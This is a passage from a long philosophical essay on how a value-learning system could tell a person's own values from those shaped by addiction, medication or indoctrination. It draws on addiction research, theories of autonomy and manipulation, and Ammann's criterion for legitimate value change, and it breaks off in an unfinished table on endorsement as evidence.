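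The human evidence is less dramatic but closer to the woman's case. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless placebos and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they said was a placebo, though they would not work for an actual placebo. People can therefore pursue a drug without knowing it or noticing any pleasure. The doses were far smaller than people normally take, so neither experiment shows how much of ordinary heavy use works this way.

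Critics of the theory have objected that addicted people often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and reply that the theory only requires wanting to grow faster than liking. They cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This answers the critics, but it also means a learner should not assume the woman no longer enjoys the drug. When she says it is the one good thing in her life, she may be describing it accurately.

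The study of drinkers also relied on ratings from the start of its ten years, which let the researchers see the gap between wanting and liking grow. A learner that meets the woman at 40 has no early ratings. It can ask her to rate both today, but the two ratings have no common unit. If she rates her wanting at 9 out of 10 and her liking at 6, the gap might be the result of 27 years of opioids, or she might use the two scales differently.

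Brain scans might seem to get round this problem. In the poker example, an observer could tell what Alice wanted only by knowing what the parts of her reasoning stood for. The theory labels two such parts by tying wanting to dopamine and liking to other circuits. Some of the best human evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease who crave their own dopamine medication and take far more than prescribed. The more dopamine a dose released in their brains, the more compulsively they reported wanting it, but dopamine release was not linked to how much they liked it. The patient in the fourth case, who developed an urge to gamble, may resemble them. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges of this kind.

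For opioids, the scans are harder to interpret. Researchers injected heroin into people who had used it for about ten years and were now on methadone, a longer-acting opioid that doctors prescribe instead. The heroin made the participants high, but the scans showed no increase in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the scans took place only 24 hours after the last methadone dose, when tolerance can hide sensitisation. They also cite a study of people who had used opioids without becoming dependent, in which morphine changed the scan signal by 8 to 9%. That change could reflect roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine. They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. Many other studies have found that reminders of opioids activate reward regions in users' brains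 and provoke craving, so the theory may well apply to opioids. However, a scan of the woman could not yet show whether it applies to her.

Even a perfect brain scan that measured how strongly the drug attracts her and how much pleasure it gives her would not show what she values, because no researcher has found a brain signal that represents a person's values.

### What craving does to the price of a dose

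*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues that measured how craving affects what people will pay for an opioid. For eight weeks, 13 people who had stopped using heroin took buprenorphine, a medication that replaces it, on a controlled schedule. They made real choices between cash and an extra dose to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They chose sometimes just before a scheduled dose, while craving, and sometimes just after it. In a separate stage, they chose between cash and an immediate extra dose.

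| State when choosing | When the extra dose would arrive | Median value |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a dose | In five days | $35 |
| Craving | In five days | $60 |
| Craving | At once | $75 |

The first two rows concern the same dose on the same future day. The participants would be overdue for their medication by then whether or not they were craving when they chose. Someone who foresaw this accurately would give the same price both times, so the $25 difference is evidence against the foresight in Becker and Murphy's model. The difference fits the account in which judgment shifts with craving, but it is also compatible with the liberal account, because people make the same error about hunger, thirst and sexual desire.

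Badger and colleagues concluded that people who are not craving underestimate how craving will affect them. The $75 for an immediate dose supports this, although some of the gap between $75 and $60 may reflect impatience. But a learner estimating what the participants value still has to choose between $35 and $60. If the value of a dose is whatever the person would pay for it when the time comes, $60 is the better estimate. If craving distorts people's judgment, $35 may be closer to what they think the dose is worth, even though it poorly predicts what they will do. Researchers face the same question when they ask whether people dependent on heroin can consent to treatment that supplies it.

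Craving also seems to affect choices that don't involve the drug. In *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002) found that even mild deprivation made patients less willing to wait for money as well as for heroin. A learner that corrected for craving only in the woman's choices about drugs would therefore miss some of its effect. If she cashed in her savings while in withdrawal, the decision might reflect the withdrawal as much as her plans.

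*Day-to-day fluctuations in craving and the value of drugs and food* reports a more recent study, which followed craving outside the laboratory. For 28 days, 67 patients with opioid use disorder and 49 other people from the community used smartphones to record their urges for opioids and for food, and what they were willing to pay for each. Within each person, the two urges varied largely independently, and each was associated with the value of its own target. The researchers also identified a distinct state of craving, linked to reminders of the drug and to drug use. Recognizing this state could help a learner decide which days' choices to trust less. The repair discussed in the previous section did not settle that question.

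A person's answers can also depend on where the learner asks the questions. Robinson and Berridge note that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, but begin to crave cigarettes as landing approaches. Craving is similarly weaker in an unfamiliar laboratory than in a drug user's normal surroundings. If the woman says in a clinic that she barely thinks about opioids, that may be true while she is there without showing how often she thinks about them at home.

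Probably no single correction for craving works for every drug. Kulkarni, Berner and colleagues (2023), in *A generalizable computational mechanism underlying the interaction between momentary craving and decision-making*, had 132 drinkers and cannabis users choose repeatedly between two machines. The better machine gave a prize 80% of the time, and which one was better changed during the game. In some rounds the prize was a coin, and in others a picture of alcohol or cannabis. The participants also rated their craving every few turns. When drinkers craved alcohol more, each unexpected result with the alcohol pictures changed their expectations more. Among cannabis users, craving had the opposite effect. In the later published version, Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that different substances may need different treatments. The participants were at moderate to high risk of addiction and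 received no actual drugs, so the results are little direct evidence about long-term opioid users. But they show that craving can change how people learn from results as well as what they want.

Some errors may come from how a person carries out a decision rather than from what they value. Setionago (2026) reports research suggesting that regular drug users may take harmful consequences into account but struggle to act on them consistently (*Addiction is linked to inconsistent decision-making, not ignoring consequences*). In the formula for noisy choice, this would mean a lower β but not a lower value for health or money. A learner that kept β fixed would wrongly conclude that these people care less about the consequences.

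### Giving up drugs for vouchers

If craving completely controlled people's behaviour, offering a small reward for abstinence would achieve nothing. Clinicians have tested this for decades through contingency management, in which patients earn vouchers or money for meeting a goal such as a drug-free urine sample. Bickel, Amass and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 39 opioid-dependent adults to standard or behavioural treatment while gradually lowering their buprenorphine dose over 26 weeks (*Effects of Adding Behavioral Treatment to Opioid Detoxification With Buprenorphine*). The behavioural treatment included vouchers for opioid-free urine samples and for taking part in therapeutic activities.

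In *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 74 randomised trials with 10,444 participants. In the nine trials that measured illicit opioid use and reported enough data, offering rewards increased abstinence by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. At that size, about 72% of patients who were offered rewards did better than the average patient who was not. The trials aimed at illicit opioids lasted about 14 weeks on average and offered at most about $10 a day. Across all the trials on abstinence, those with larger rewards tended to find larger effects.

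These results rule out the extreme planner in which the drug determines behaviour regardless of what else is on offer. Redish makes the same point about prices, noting that drug users buy less as a drug becomes more expensive, though addicted people keep buying until the price is much higher. But people who respond to incentives may still be compelled in Robinson and Berridge's sense, because Robinson and Berridge expect a motivational compulsion to respond to rewards and punishments too. The trials therefore distinguish their theory from a cruder idea of compulsion, but not from the liberal account.

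The size of the rewards is more revealing. Getting opioids takes most of the woman's time and money, so she already gives up far more than $10 a day to keep using. If she keeps using despite that loss because she values the drug so highly, it would be surprising if another $10 a day stopped her. The vouchers' effect is easier to explain if her judgment shifts. Vouchers arrive soon and reliably, while most of the benefits of stopping are distant, so a small voucher can compete with a dose when a large future benefit cannot.

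A defender of the liberal account can reply that the patients in these trials were mostly on methadone, which protected them from withdrawal. An illicit dose may have been worth little more to them than the voucher. They had also entered treatment, so many of them probably wanted to cut down. Without the medication, the woman might turn down the same offer, and the learner would not know whether she refused because of her values or because she expected withdrawal.

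Meta-analyses also disagree about what happens when the rewards stop. Bolívar and colleagues found only seven trials with usable follow-up results, and in those the average effect had fallen to 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites another meta-analysis, which found that abstinence a year later was more common than after other treatments. The two analyses covered different groups of patients, so both could be right. If the effect disappears, the vouchers probably outweighed the drug for a while without changing how much patients valued it. If the effect lasts, abstinence may have weakened the pull of the drug or given people time to find other things they value more.

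### What this can show about someone who began at 13

A learner could apply most of these methods to the woman. It could ask her to price a future dose before and after her medication, record her urges and her enjoyment for a month, and see whether she accepts vouchers for abstaining. If she wants opioids most on days when she expects to enjoy them least, prices them low whenever she is not craving them, and gives them up for $10 a day, that would be good evidence that the drug often overrides the judgment she makes when calm.

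It would be much weaker evidence about what she would have valued without opioids. The experiments compare people who are craving with the same people, or similar people, who are not, and every measurement comes after the drug use began. If someone became dependent at 35, their calm judgment has a history from before the drug, and friends might confirm that it sounds like the person they knew. The woman's calm judgment has no such history, because she was already dependent when she learned what to expect of other people, what work she could manage and what counted as a good day. If she says on a calm morning that she only wants a quiet life, opioids may have shaped that wish as much as they shape her craving.

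Waiting until she is sober would not remove the difficulty. Sensitisation can outlast drug use by years, and two years of recovery would teach her things she would have had no reason to learn if she had never used opioids. Reports by recovered users can show how people come to see their earlier wishes, but life after opioids differs from a life in which they were never used. Of the four accounts, only Becker and Murphy's offers a formula for that life, and applying it requires figures for an adult with no past use, which the learner does not have.

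Liking and calm judgment are also both open to objection as standards. People value many things they do not enjoy. Redish mentions the poet Osip Mandelstam, who went on writing after Stalin had imprisoned him for it, and it is implausible that his poetry mattered to him only as much as he liked the experience. If liking were the standard, the drinkers whose liking for alcohol stayed high would count as valuing it highly, however often they said they wished to stop. Using calm judgment as the standard requires a reason to trust it more than judgment under craving, since the person holds both sincerely.

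Scientific descriptions of addiction can hide this assumption. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* describes Robinson and Berridge's theory as one in which the brain overvalues a drug relative to its objective benefit, whether or not the person endorses that valuation. A learner can call this overvaluing only if it already has some measure of the benefit. Redish is clearer that research can explain why people continue to use a drug and how they could change, but that whether they should change is a separate decision, which the computational models do not address.

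The learner can still make progress when several standards agree. If the woman enjoys opioids little, would pay little for them when calm, and says on most days that she wants to stop, then almost any reasonable standard counts against simply serving her craving. The disagreement between standards matters more if the measures conflict, for instance if she enjoys opioids, would pay a lot for them even when calm, and wants to stop only when her sister is in the room. It also matters if she approves of the craving itself, like the willing addict in a well-known example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Her wanting might exceed her liking by just as much, but it would be harder to argue that the drug was overriding her values.

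## What makes a value a person's own

Frankfurt's willing addict cannot resist his craving but is glad to have it. Whether a learner should count the craving among the addict's values depends on what makes a value a person's own. Philosophers give two main answers. On a structural account, a value is a person's own if it fits their present attitudes in the right way. On a historical account, it also matters how the person acquired it. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the prisoner, whose captors may have given him his creed. The man from the sect is a hard case for both, because he had no values before the sect began teaching him.

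### What people think of their own desires

Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from higher-order desires, which are about the person's desires. He compared two addicts who will both take their drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything to overcome it, so when he gives in, he acts against his own will. The willing addict wants to have the craving and to act on it. Talbert explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009) that the willing addict also lacks an important kind of freedom, but has made his will his own by endorsing the desire that moves him.

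A learner could apply Frankfurt's account without knowing the woman's earlier values, by asking what she thinks of her cravings, but her answer changes from day to day. For a desire to be a person's own, Frankfurt required the person to be wholeheartedly behind it and the desire to fit reasonably well with the rest of their attitudes. The woman may not be wholehearted about either taking the drug or stopping, and then his account doesn't tell the learner which desire is hers.

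People can also disown a desire too easily. Talbert imagines someone who neglects an obligation for a trivial pastime while sincerely disapproving of their desire for it. The disapproval is no excuse, because the choice still shows how little they cared about the obligation. Talbert cites the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that strong desires usually seduce people instead of overpowering them. If the woman's craving works this way, she is partly persuaded each time that giving in is worthwhile, so a learner could not simply subtract the craving from her values.

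Alfred Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as writing that when someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", at least for moral responsibility. Many philosophers reject this. On his view, if the prisoner endorses his creed without reservation, and it fits with everything else he now thinks, it is as much his as if he had found it in a library.

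The obvious objection is that captors who can make someone adopt a creed can also make him approve of it. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Talbert responds by focusing on what a person treats as a reason instead of on levels of desire. On this view, if someone injures others because he gives their suffering little weight, they can reasonably blame him, even if somebody else made him indifferent.

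Talbert's answer is more useful for deciding whether to blame the prisoner than for deciding how to help him. To blame him, the people he mistreats only need to know how he regards them now, but a helper needs to know what would be good for him. Suppose the creed requires him to send his savings to his former captors. We could blame him for cruelty he commits because of the creed and still doubt that an assistant would help him by making the transfer.

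This gap affects much of the literature. Frankfurt's theory was originally about free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, and Mele and most of his critics argue about moral responsibility. Their cases are a good test of whether history matters, but deciding whom to blame doesn't settle which values to serve.

### Ann and Beth

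In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr retells Mele's best-known case against the structural account, which concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her equally talented colleague Beth has concluded, after years of careful reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to work out what Ann values and brainwashers to instil the same values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth then stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would never have done before.

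Ann and Beth now have the same relevant attitudes, so a structural account has to treat their devotion to philosophy alike. Many people think the devotion is Ann's own but not Beth's, and the women differ only in their pasts.

Some defenders of the structural account look for a hidden difference in the manipulated person's present state. The philosopher David Shoemaker suggests that Beth could not critically examine her implanted values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a brainwasher could leave her ability to reflect intact and make the new values central. She would then judge the rest of her life by those values and seldom think to question them.

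Mele's own explanation has two parts. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values. As a result, she is practically unable to shed the new values, because nothing she could voluntarily do would weaken them. Mele says that a person who meets both conditions is compelled to have the value and doesn't possess it autonomously. This part of his theory is directly about whose value it is, so it is more relevant to the learner's question than his work on blame.

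Acquiring a value freely is not enough to make it a person's own either. In another of Mele's examples, an addiction specialist decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience first-hand. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire at once, but by then she can't, even though she chose to acquire it. Even if the woman of 40 had chosen opioids freely, a learner would still have to check whether she could now stop wanting them.

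The patient's drug seems a clear case of bypassing, though nobody set out to manipulate the patient. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, contrast bypassing views with views that locate the problem in being subject to another person's will. They discuss Natalie, a gentle woman whom a natural force transforms. A bypassing view applies to both Natalie and the patient, while someone who thinks that only a manipulator can take a person's values away needs a separate explanation for these cases.

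The prisoner's case is less clear, because it depends on what his captors did. If they kept him awake until he repeated their slogans, they bypassed his judgment. If they argued with him every day for years, they may have bypassed it only in part, by cutting him off from anyone who disagreed.

### Would the person reject how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test in which the person judges how their value developed. In his original version, as Weimer reports it, a value is autonomous if the person approved of the way it developed, or would have approved, and the approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In the later version, a value is not autonomous if the person would feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically and at length, with an accurate account of its origins.

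To apply this test to the prisoner, a learner would show him the best available account of what his captors did and ask what he thinks of it. He might be appalled and begin to doubt the creed. Or he might say that captivity was terrible but that he could not have seen the truth without it, in which case the creed passes the test.

Weimer objects that people's present attitudes determine how they respond, so the test will have trouble with cases like Ann and Beth. Beth would review her history with Ann's values. She might well decide, perhaps quite rationally, that the dean had behaved badly but that she was lucky anyway. Christman's test can therefore detect incomplete manipulation but may miss thorough manipulation. The next section covers how much weight such approval deserves.

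### People with no earlier self

In the thought experiment Mele uses against Frankfurt, brainwashers erase values that Beth had spent years refining. The man from the sect never had any such values. His parents and teachers didn't bypass his ability to assess values when they first told him what mattered, because he didn't have that ability yet. A loving family that taught him to share his toys wouldn't have bypassed it either, for the same reason.

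In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle compares loss of control over oneself to usurpation. A usurper can seize power from within a state, and an addiction or an implanted desire can likewise take control from within a person. The comparison makes sense for Beth, who had values of her own to displace. It isn't clear that the man ever had such values, so it isn't clear that the sect usurped anything.

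The paradox in Noggle's title arises for everyone. If a value is a person's own only when values they already owned led them to accept it, then those earlier values need the same support, and so do the values before them. Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, shows that both kinds of account face this sort of regress. A structural account seems to need an endless series of higher-order desires, and a historical account an endlessly long past. People have neither, so on these accounts nobody would own any values.

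*Becoming authentic* (Mortimer, 2025) describes a teenager, Hana, whose parents and community have always controlled her. She comes to feel that her deepest values are not her own, and thinks of going to college or moving abroad to become her own person. But she would be making that choice on the basis of the values her upbringing gave her, so it might be no more her own than they are. If she ignored those values, she would have no basis for choosing. The man from the sect would be in the same position if he ever began to doubt.

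One response is to require less of a person's first values. *Personal Autonomy*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that contains Noggle's chapter, lists him among those who think any desire to create ourselves must respect limits of plausibility. If nobody can create their first values, it is unreasonable to require it. First values would then count as a person's own even though the person didn't create them, and the man's would count too, unless there is something wrong with a sect upbringing in particular.

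Mortimer proposes that a person's self partly consists of other people. On this view, a child who relies on parents and friends to decide something is expressing a self that includes them, and so can act authentically from the start. But it is hard to decide who belongs in that self. Mortimer thinks the bonds in an abusive family, such as the one Hana later marries into, are probably too corrupt for its members to be part of her. The man's faith expresses who he is if the sect is part of his self, but may not if the sect's bonds are corrupt. To tell which is the case, a learner would already need to know whether the sect had wronged him.

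The philosopher Sarah Buss drops the requirement that people endorse their values. In her view, people fail to act autonomously when some form of human malfunctioning decisively shapes what they intend. This fits the woman, if her dependence is an illness, and the patient, if the drug is disrupting how the brain normally works. It hardly applies to the man from the sect, who is healthy and functions well among people who share his faith. Taylor defends Buss's theory with additions, arguing that it is incomplete without an explanation of how autonomy develops.

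In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) argues that a person can be guided by values they are still trying to acquire. This is meant to resolve the paradox that if new values follow from a person's old ones, the person is only working out who they already were, and if they don't, the person didn't bring about the change. For example, someone who tries to appreciate music they can't yet enjoy is guided by an appreciation they don't yet have. This doesn't tell us whether the man's first values are his, but it does suggest looking for signs that he is trying to learn to value something new, such as an interest in outsiders' books that he can't quite explain.

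### Instant agents and children

Mele requires only that a person's history lack certain kinds of manipulation, not that people have a past of their own making. To show why, he imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, he sees nothing to stop her from being responsible for her first action. He remains undecided about his "minutelings", grown bodies that receive a copy of someone's mind and live for at most a minute.

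According to Mele, people are not responsible for an action if all of these conditions hold:

- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- They were responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, without their consent or fault, suddenly and radically changed their values so that the action appealed to them.
- They now either cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike the ones they lost.

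Mele's conditions don't cover the man's gift to the sect, because he had no earlier values that ruled it out. They also don't cover the prisoner if his captors took years to change his values, since the change was then neither sudden nor recent. Either man may still not be responsible, because Mele offers the conditions as enough to remove responsibility and leaves open whether other histories remove it too.

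Mele's examples about children show how he would extend the idea. Mickey is a kind little boy who is about to perform the first action he might be responsible for. Suppose manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and he gleefully does something nasty the next morning. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey was not yet responsible for his old values, but he had learned from the consequences of his actions and changed some of his behaviour. He therefore had some control over what he valued, and the new values are very different from his old ones.

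If Mele is right about Mickey, even a child's modest part in shaping her values can matter. For the woman who became dependent at 13, the opioids may have interrupted values that were already partly hers. This gives a learner a reason not to dismiss the values she had at 12 on the grounds that a child's values are not really her own work. The man from the sect has no such claim, because he never had a kinder or freer set of values for the sect to erase.

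Some philosophers treat childhood separately. Mele discusses Michael McKenna's suggestion that it doesn't matter how children acquire their initial values, unless the values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. By this standard, most of what a peaceful sect teaches would be acceptable.

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish childhood from a later stage, when people can use the values they have to assess new ones. For the later stage, Haji and Cuypers object to influences that bypass a person's capacities, much as Mele does. Young children don't yet have values to be true to, so Haji and Cuypers judge a child's education by its effect on the adult the child becomes. An authentic education gives a child first values and habits of thought that don't prevent the child from becoming a responsible adult who can evaluate them. On this view, whatever the sect taught the man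 at five, it wronged him if it left him unable to think for himself as an adult.

### Cyr's argument from luck

Cyr uses children's first values to argue against historical accounts. The argument relies on constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is, and has two premises:

1. People whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be morally responsible for what they do.
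2. Beth and others who have undergone such manipulation do not differ in any relevant way from people who act responsibly on characters they have entirely by luck.

It follows that Beth can be responsible for reviewing the manuscript, despite her history.

Cyr thinks we have to accept the first premise or say that nobody is ever responsible for anything, because every child's first responsible action comes from a character the child did not choose. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson and Neil Levy, do conclude that nobody is responsible. Marcela Herdova strengthens their case by arguing that adults cannot rationally choose a major change in their values either, because they can't yet have the reasons that would justify it. Cyr grants this for the sake of argument, but answers that people can still make a character their own gradually, through smaller changes.

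Mele rejects the second premise. He argues that ordinary children, like Mickey, have some control over their values before they are responsible for anything, while Beth had none over hers. Cyr replies with two boys, Tony and Anton, who have the same values and abilities. Tony grew up with these values, while manipulators have just given them to Anton. Neither boy is responsible for having them, so Cyr thinks both are responsible for what they do next, whereas Mele thinks only Tony is.

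Since people's intuitions about the boys differ, Cyr adds two arguments. One concerns recovery from manipulation. Mele accepts that after a year of her new life, Beth could come to embrace her implanted values on reflection and become responsible for acting on them, but he doesn't fully explain when or how this happens. Cyr thinks she is slightly responsible from the start and becomes more so as she examines and reshapes those values.

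The other concerns weak influence. Mele imagines Carl, who has given up snacks but gives in to an urge about one day in ten. If someone flashes a hidden message that produces one more ordinary urge, Carl still seems responsible for eating the snack. But the message could be made gradually stronger, until Carl has as little control as Beth. Unless responsibility comes in degrees, he must switch at some exact point from fully responsible to not responsible at all, which is hard to believe.

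Cyr concludes that present attitudes are enough to make people responsible to some extent, and that history affects how much. Manuel Vargas and David Brink go further, holding that people remain fully responsible after manipulation that transforms them. Cyr thinks this is too counterintuitive, and gives the example of a wicked man who suddenly converts to a religion and then does something good. The man deserves some credit, but less than someone who had worked to become good. The prisoner, who remembers his former self as selfish and lost, may resemble this convert.

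If ownership works in the same way, a learner should give a value more weight the more the person has done to shape it, rather than sort values into those that are the person's own and those that are not. The man from the sect would then start with as much ownership of his values as any other child. Their weight now would depend on whether he has spent the decades since childhood examining and adapting what the sect taught him or only repeating it. Cyr doesn't say how to measure this, so the learner could at best rank the values, not give them exact weights.

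### Telling indoctrination from education

If people can't create their own first values, the man's case may depend on whether the sect educated or indoctrinated him. Philosophers of education have looked for the difference between the two in what teachers teach, how they teach it, what they intend and what effect they have. In the table's loving upbringing, parents teach a child to be honest and to put family first.

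| Where the difference might lie | The sect | A loving upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Content: teachers pass on doctrines that nobody can prove | Indoctrination, if it teaches revealed truths | Also indoctrination, since the parents can't prove that family comes first |
| Method: teachers rely on something other than reasons | Indoctrination, if it relies on fear, repetition and isolation | Also indoctrination at first, since praise and example come before reasons |
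| Intention: teachers want the belief to survive any argument | Unclear, if the elders sincerely expect honest questions to confirm the faith | Often indoctrination, since many parents hope that nothing will ever talk their child out of honesty |
| Effect: the pupil can no longer weigh reasons against the belief | Depends on what the man can do now | Usually not, if the child can later ask why honesty matters |

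If we judge an upbringing by the values it teaches or by the methods it uses, we condemn too many upbringings. We could narrow the method test to threats, deception and cutting children off from other views, which would separate many sects from most families. But the narrower test would also accept a gentle sect that uses none of these methods and still produces adults who cannot imagine being wrong.

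Other people's intentions are a poor guide to whether a value is a person's own, because kind people can close a child's mind without meaning to. The elders may love the man and believe they are saving him. His parents may have wanted to give him a choice but never met anyone who lived differently.

The effect on later openness works best, and like Haji and Cuypers's account, it is forward-looking. Lopez (2013) argues that indoctrination is at least as much about values and deliberation as about instilling beliefs, which has been philosophers' traditional focus. This is a reason to define the effect broadly. For instance, a sect might teach a boy that doubt is a temptation, and so change how he responds to every reason he later meets.

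This test has problems too. Many people with loving parents could not seriously consider torturing an animal, whatever arguments they heard, and nobody thinks their parents indoctrinated them. A defender of the test can say that such people can still understand and answer the arguments. But then the man may pass as well, if he can explain what outsiders think and why he disagrees. Temperament also affects how open people are, so the sect might not have caused his rigidity. And he might hold his faith rigidly but still have made it his own through years of prayer and sacrifice.

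The test does have a practical advantage for a learner without a baseline, because it concerns abilities the man either has or lacks now. A later section covers the empirical question of whether sects generally reduce these abilities.

### Ammann's proposal for AI alignment

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. The next post in the series argues that whether a change of values is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good. A change is more legitimate the more the person determines it and the more they can slow, stop or redirect it.

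Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he hears it. Another joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A third gradually becomes obsessed as a recommendation system shows them video after video. Ammann considers the first change largely legitimate, the second largely illegitimate, and the third somewhere in between. On this view, an AI system should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

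Readers of the post raised several objections. Cults are bad at keeping members, so they may be a poor example of lasting change. Antidepressants act directly on the brain and can change what people care about, yet most people welcome the result. Consent might explain that, but people can agree to a medicine without knowing what it will do to them, as the patient may have done. A voluntary process can also go badly wrong. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill they choose to take, and each pill makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Every pill they take makes the next one more acceptable to them.

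Another reader argued that some changes might be acceptable even though the person can't stop halfway, just as it may be safer not to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge, and that a better-informed version of the person might approve of such a change. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that there is always a single better-informed version, or that anyone could know what it would accept. Ammann admitted that the criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but preferred losing those changes to risking much worse outcomes.

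The criterion is least helpful for first values. An infant has no control over how its values form, so the sect's first lessons and a loving family's would be equally illegitimate. Ammann calls the proposal a starting point and names parenting and education among the areas that still need work. The ability to change course is the more useful half of the criterion here, because it applies at every age. The man could not choose his first lessons, but a learner can consider whether he could have slowed or left the process at 15 or 30, and what he would have lost by doing so.

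### What a learner can look for

On a structural account, the learner looks at the prisoner's present attitudes, so it needs no record of his past. It would ask whether he wants to hold his creed, whether he has reservations, and whether the creed fits with how he treats his friends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar standard to real conversations with AI systems. If a user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values, the study counts this as genuine moral learning, even if their position has changed. This standard is easy to apply, but a thoroughly manipulated prisoner could meet it if he had thought about his creed and felt that it was his.

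On a historical account, the learner looks for evidence of how the person's values changed, which can survive even when no record of the earlier values does. Pharmacy records may show when the patient started the drug, and bank records may show when the gambling began. Other prisoners could describe what the captors did. Such evidence may be enough to show that a value is not the person's own, but it does not show what the learner should put in its place.

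Even a record of a person's earlier values might not show which values are their own. Mortimer says that Hana could not choose authentically by asking what her younger self would have done, because she no longer holds her younger self's values. The same may be true of the prisoner if his old values are completely gone. His old letters, if they turned up, would then describe values he no longer holds.

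The question of which values are his own may have no definite answer for the man from the sect. If people own only the values they created, he owns none, and neither does anyone else. If a person's first values count as their own by default, his faith is his own. If first values count only when education leaves people able to question them, the answer depends on abilities he may have to some degree, and nobody has established how much is enough. Even a complete record of his childhood would not settle the question, because philosophers could still disagree about which parts of it were relevant.

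## Whether later endorsement settles the question

The prisoner might learn exactly what his captors did to him and still say he is glad to have his creed. People could take his approval to show that he values the creed now, that he would have come to value it without his captors, or that they did nothing wrong in changing him. These are different claims, so a learner may need to look beyond his approval, even though he should know better than anyone whether the creed suits him.

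To settle the whole question, his endorsement would have to show all of these. The argument would go like this:

1. He sincerely endorses the creed, so he values it now.
2. People are more likely to endorse a value if they would have come to it anyway, so he probably would have come to this one without his captors.
3. Approval afterwards works like consent beforehand, so his captors did not wrong him.
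4. If someone values something now, would have valued it anyway and suffered no wrong in acquiring the value, a learner should treat it like any other value.

It would follow that the learner should serve the creed as it would serve a religion he had chosen freely. Premise 4 is the least controversial, although even an ordinary value can be overridden when acting on it would harm other people.

### What the person values now

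Endorsement is good evidence for premise 1. If the prisoner says, calmly and with nothing to fear, that he would keep his creed if he could choose again, he very probably holds it. The philosopher Bernard Williams notes in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that coercive power can train people to accept its use, so a learner should question the prisoner away from anyone who could punish him for his answer.

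The learner also needs to know what the prisoner is endorsing. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009), a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. The owner can be glad the bag went in and still demand payment for the wet belongings. In *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015), a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money without thinking that the parent was right to gamble. The prisoner could likewise be glad of his creed, think his captivity was unjustified and want his captors taken to court. If he says "I'm glad it happened", he could mean any of several things, so it would be better to ask him about the creed, the captivity and the captors separately.

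Some people's answers change from day to day, as the woman's do. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked whether there is any limit to how often a person's change of mind can alter our verdict on what somebody did to them. Chwang replies that the same puzzle arises before an intervention. The latest opinion is not always the best one, because someone may refuse a procedure while sober and agree to it a day later while drunk. Joel Feinberg proposed following the decision the person made most voluntarily.

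Feinberg's rule would favour what the woman says when she is neither craving nor in withdrawal. But Chwang doubts that the rule always works, and imagines a creature that is confused for all but five minutes of its life. It usually likes wearing its red hat, but in those five minutes it decides that the hat is demeaning and asks never to wear it again. Chwang has no firm view on whether to take the hat away. If the woman had only a few clear hours a month, a learner would face a similar choice between her judgment in those hours and the one she holds the rest of the time.

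### A test for endorsement as evidence

Premise 2 is about what the prisoner would have valued without his captors. His endorsement is evidence of this only if people who would have come to the creed anyway endorse it more often than people who would not. The figures below are illustrative and assume that, before the prisoner speaks, the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that the prisoner would have held the creed anyway.

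| Chance of endorsing the creed if he would have held it anyway | Chance of endorsing it if he would not | Probability he would have held it anyway, once he endorses it | The same probability if he declines to endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
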